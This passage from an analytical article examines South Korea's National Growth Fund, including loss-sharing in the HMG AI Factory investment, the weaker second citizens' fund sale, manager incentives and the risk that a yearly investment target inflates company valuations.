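Subordinating some shares can greatly change who bears a loss. Suppose HMG AI Factory's shares lose 200 billion won in value. If all shareholders rank equally, the public fund loses 98 billion won and Hyundai's affiliates lose 102 billion. If the fund's shares were subordinated, it would lose the whole 200 billion and the affiliates would lose nothing. The fund's shares are not described as subordinated, and there would be little reason to protect the affiliates this way, since they will control the project and use its chips.

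The argument for protection is stronger in the fund for ordinary citizens, who have no control over the investments. Yet demand still fell with the protection in place. The first such fund sold out its 600 billion won in five business days in May 2026. The second, in October, had the same target but sold only 86.6% of it in ten business days, 김 reported. Average daily sales fell from 120 billion won to about 52 billion.

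The state offered to take the first losses both times, but the stock market was strong in May and weak by October (김, 2026, *'정부가 손실 먼저 떠안는데'…2차 국민성장펀드 완판 실패한 이유*). 박 (2026), in *넉 달 만에 뒤바뀐 흥행 성적표···국민성장펀드 2차 고전한 이유*, also blamed low returns and the long time investors had to leave their money in the fund. Securities firms took over what the banks had failed to sell, which helps explain why sales rose from an interim 79.3% to the final figure.

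Protection against losses does little for an investor who mainly fears a poor return. Over five years, 10 million won grows to about 11.6 million at 3% a year, compared with about 12.8 million at 5% elsewhere. An investor who earns the lower return is about 1.2 million won worse off, but the state pays nothing because the fund has made no loss. Tax benefits may make up part of the difference.

The shortfall of about 80 billion won suggests that ordinary investors are less confident about returns than the first sale implied. It is too small to threaten the programme's finances, given the 40 trillion won planned for 2027. Low expected returns were already a concern before the fund opened, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Officially Launch on the 10th*.

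In June, the FSC had tried to improve returns by letting managers put their own subordinated money into the citizens' funds and earn performance fees of up to 20%, according to 박 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 수익률 높인다···운용사 성과보수 최대 20% 확대*. Managers with their own money at risk have a good reason to avoid bad investments, though how strong that reason is depends on the size of their stake.

Suppose a manager puts 5 billion won into a 100 billion won fund and takes the first losses. If the fund loses 30 billion, the manager loses 5 billion and other investors lose 25 billion. If it gains 30 billion, a 20% fee on the whole gain would bring the manager 6 billion, plus the profit on its own stake. Once the first 5 billion is gone, the manager has nothing more to lose and may take bigger risks to win it back, while the state would bear the next losses.

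### Can the fund find enough good projects?

Experts raised doubts about the fund's plans before it made its first investment. In November 2025, Jung Myungho, an expert on the staff of the National Assembly's policy committee, found that the fund had no detailed business plan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission's New Projects Budget for Next Year*. A month later, financial experts warned in Asia Business Daily's *Expert Opinions from the Financial Investment Sector* that good investments would be hard to identify and that public money could inflate company valuations.

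The higher a company's valuation, the smaller the share the fund gets for its money. If a chip designer worth 1.6 trillion won sells 400 billion won of new shares, the buyers own 20% of it. If competition among investors pushes the starting value up to 3.6 trillion, the same 400 billion buys only 10%, even if the technology and the factory are identical. If the company is later worth 6 trillion won and has issued no more shares, the 20% stake would be worth 1.2 trillion and the 10% stake 600 billion.

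Asia Business Daily's *Concentration of Investment in a Few Companies May Inflate Valuations* made this argument in February 2026. It also warned that a surge of policy money could make venture capital firms careless, and recommended adjusting the pace of funding and judging results over a longer period. The government instead raised the annual goal. This led to calls for clearer investment principles, which 이데일리 reported in late November.

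There is no shortage of proposals or private money, but the managers of the blind funds are only starting to choose companies, and KDB's 122 refusals suggest that many proposals are not ready for investment. More money could worsen the problem if managers have to compete for the same few companies.

A higher goal also encourages big deals. The five projects in November averaged 866 billion won. To place 40 trillion won, the fund would need about 46 projects of that size, or 421 the size of NX3's. It will place part of the money through other investment funds, but officials who have to meet a yearly total have a strong reason to prefer one large borrower to dozens of small ones. Large borrowers are often safer too, so the goal can push money towards the companies that need it least.

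The November round took the fund close to its 2026 goal with a month left in the year. There is no evidence that the goal influenced the decision on Hyundai, and the committee had other reasons to support the project. But KDB can count an approval toward the goal on the day of the vote, while a bad loan may take years to show up. Better measures for HMG AI Factory would be how many hours its GPUs run and whether it repays its loans on time.
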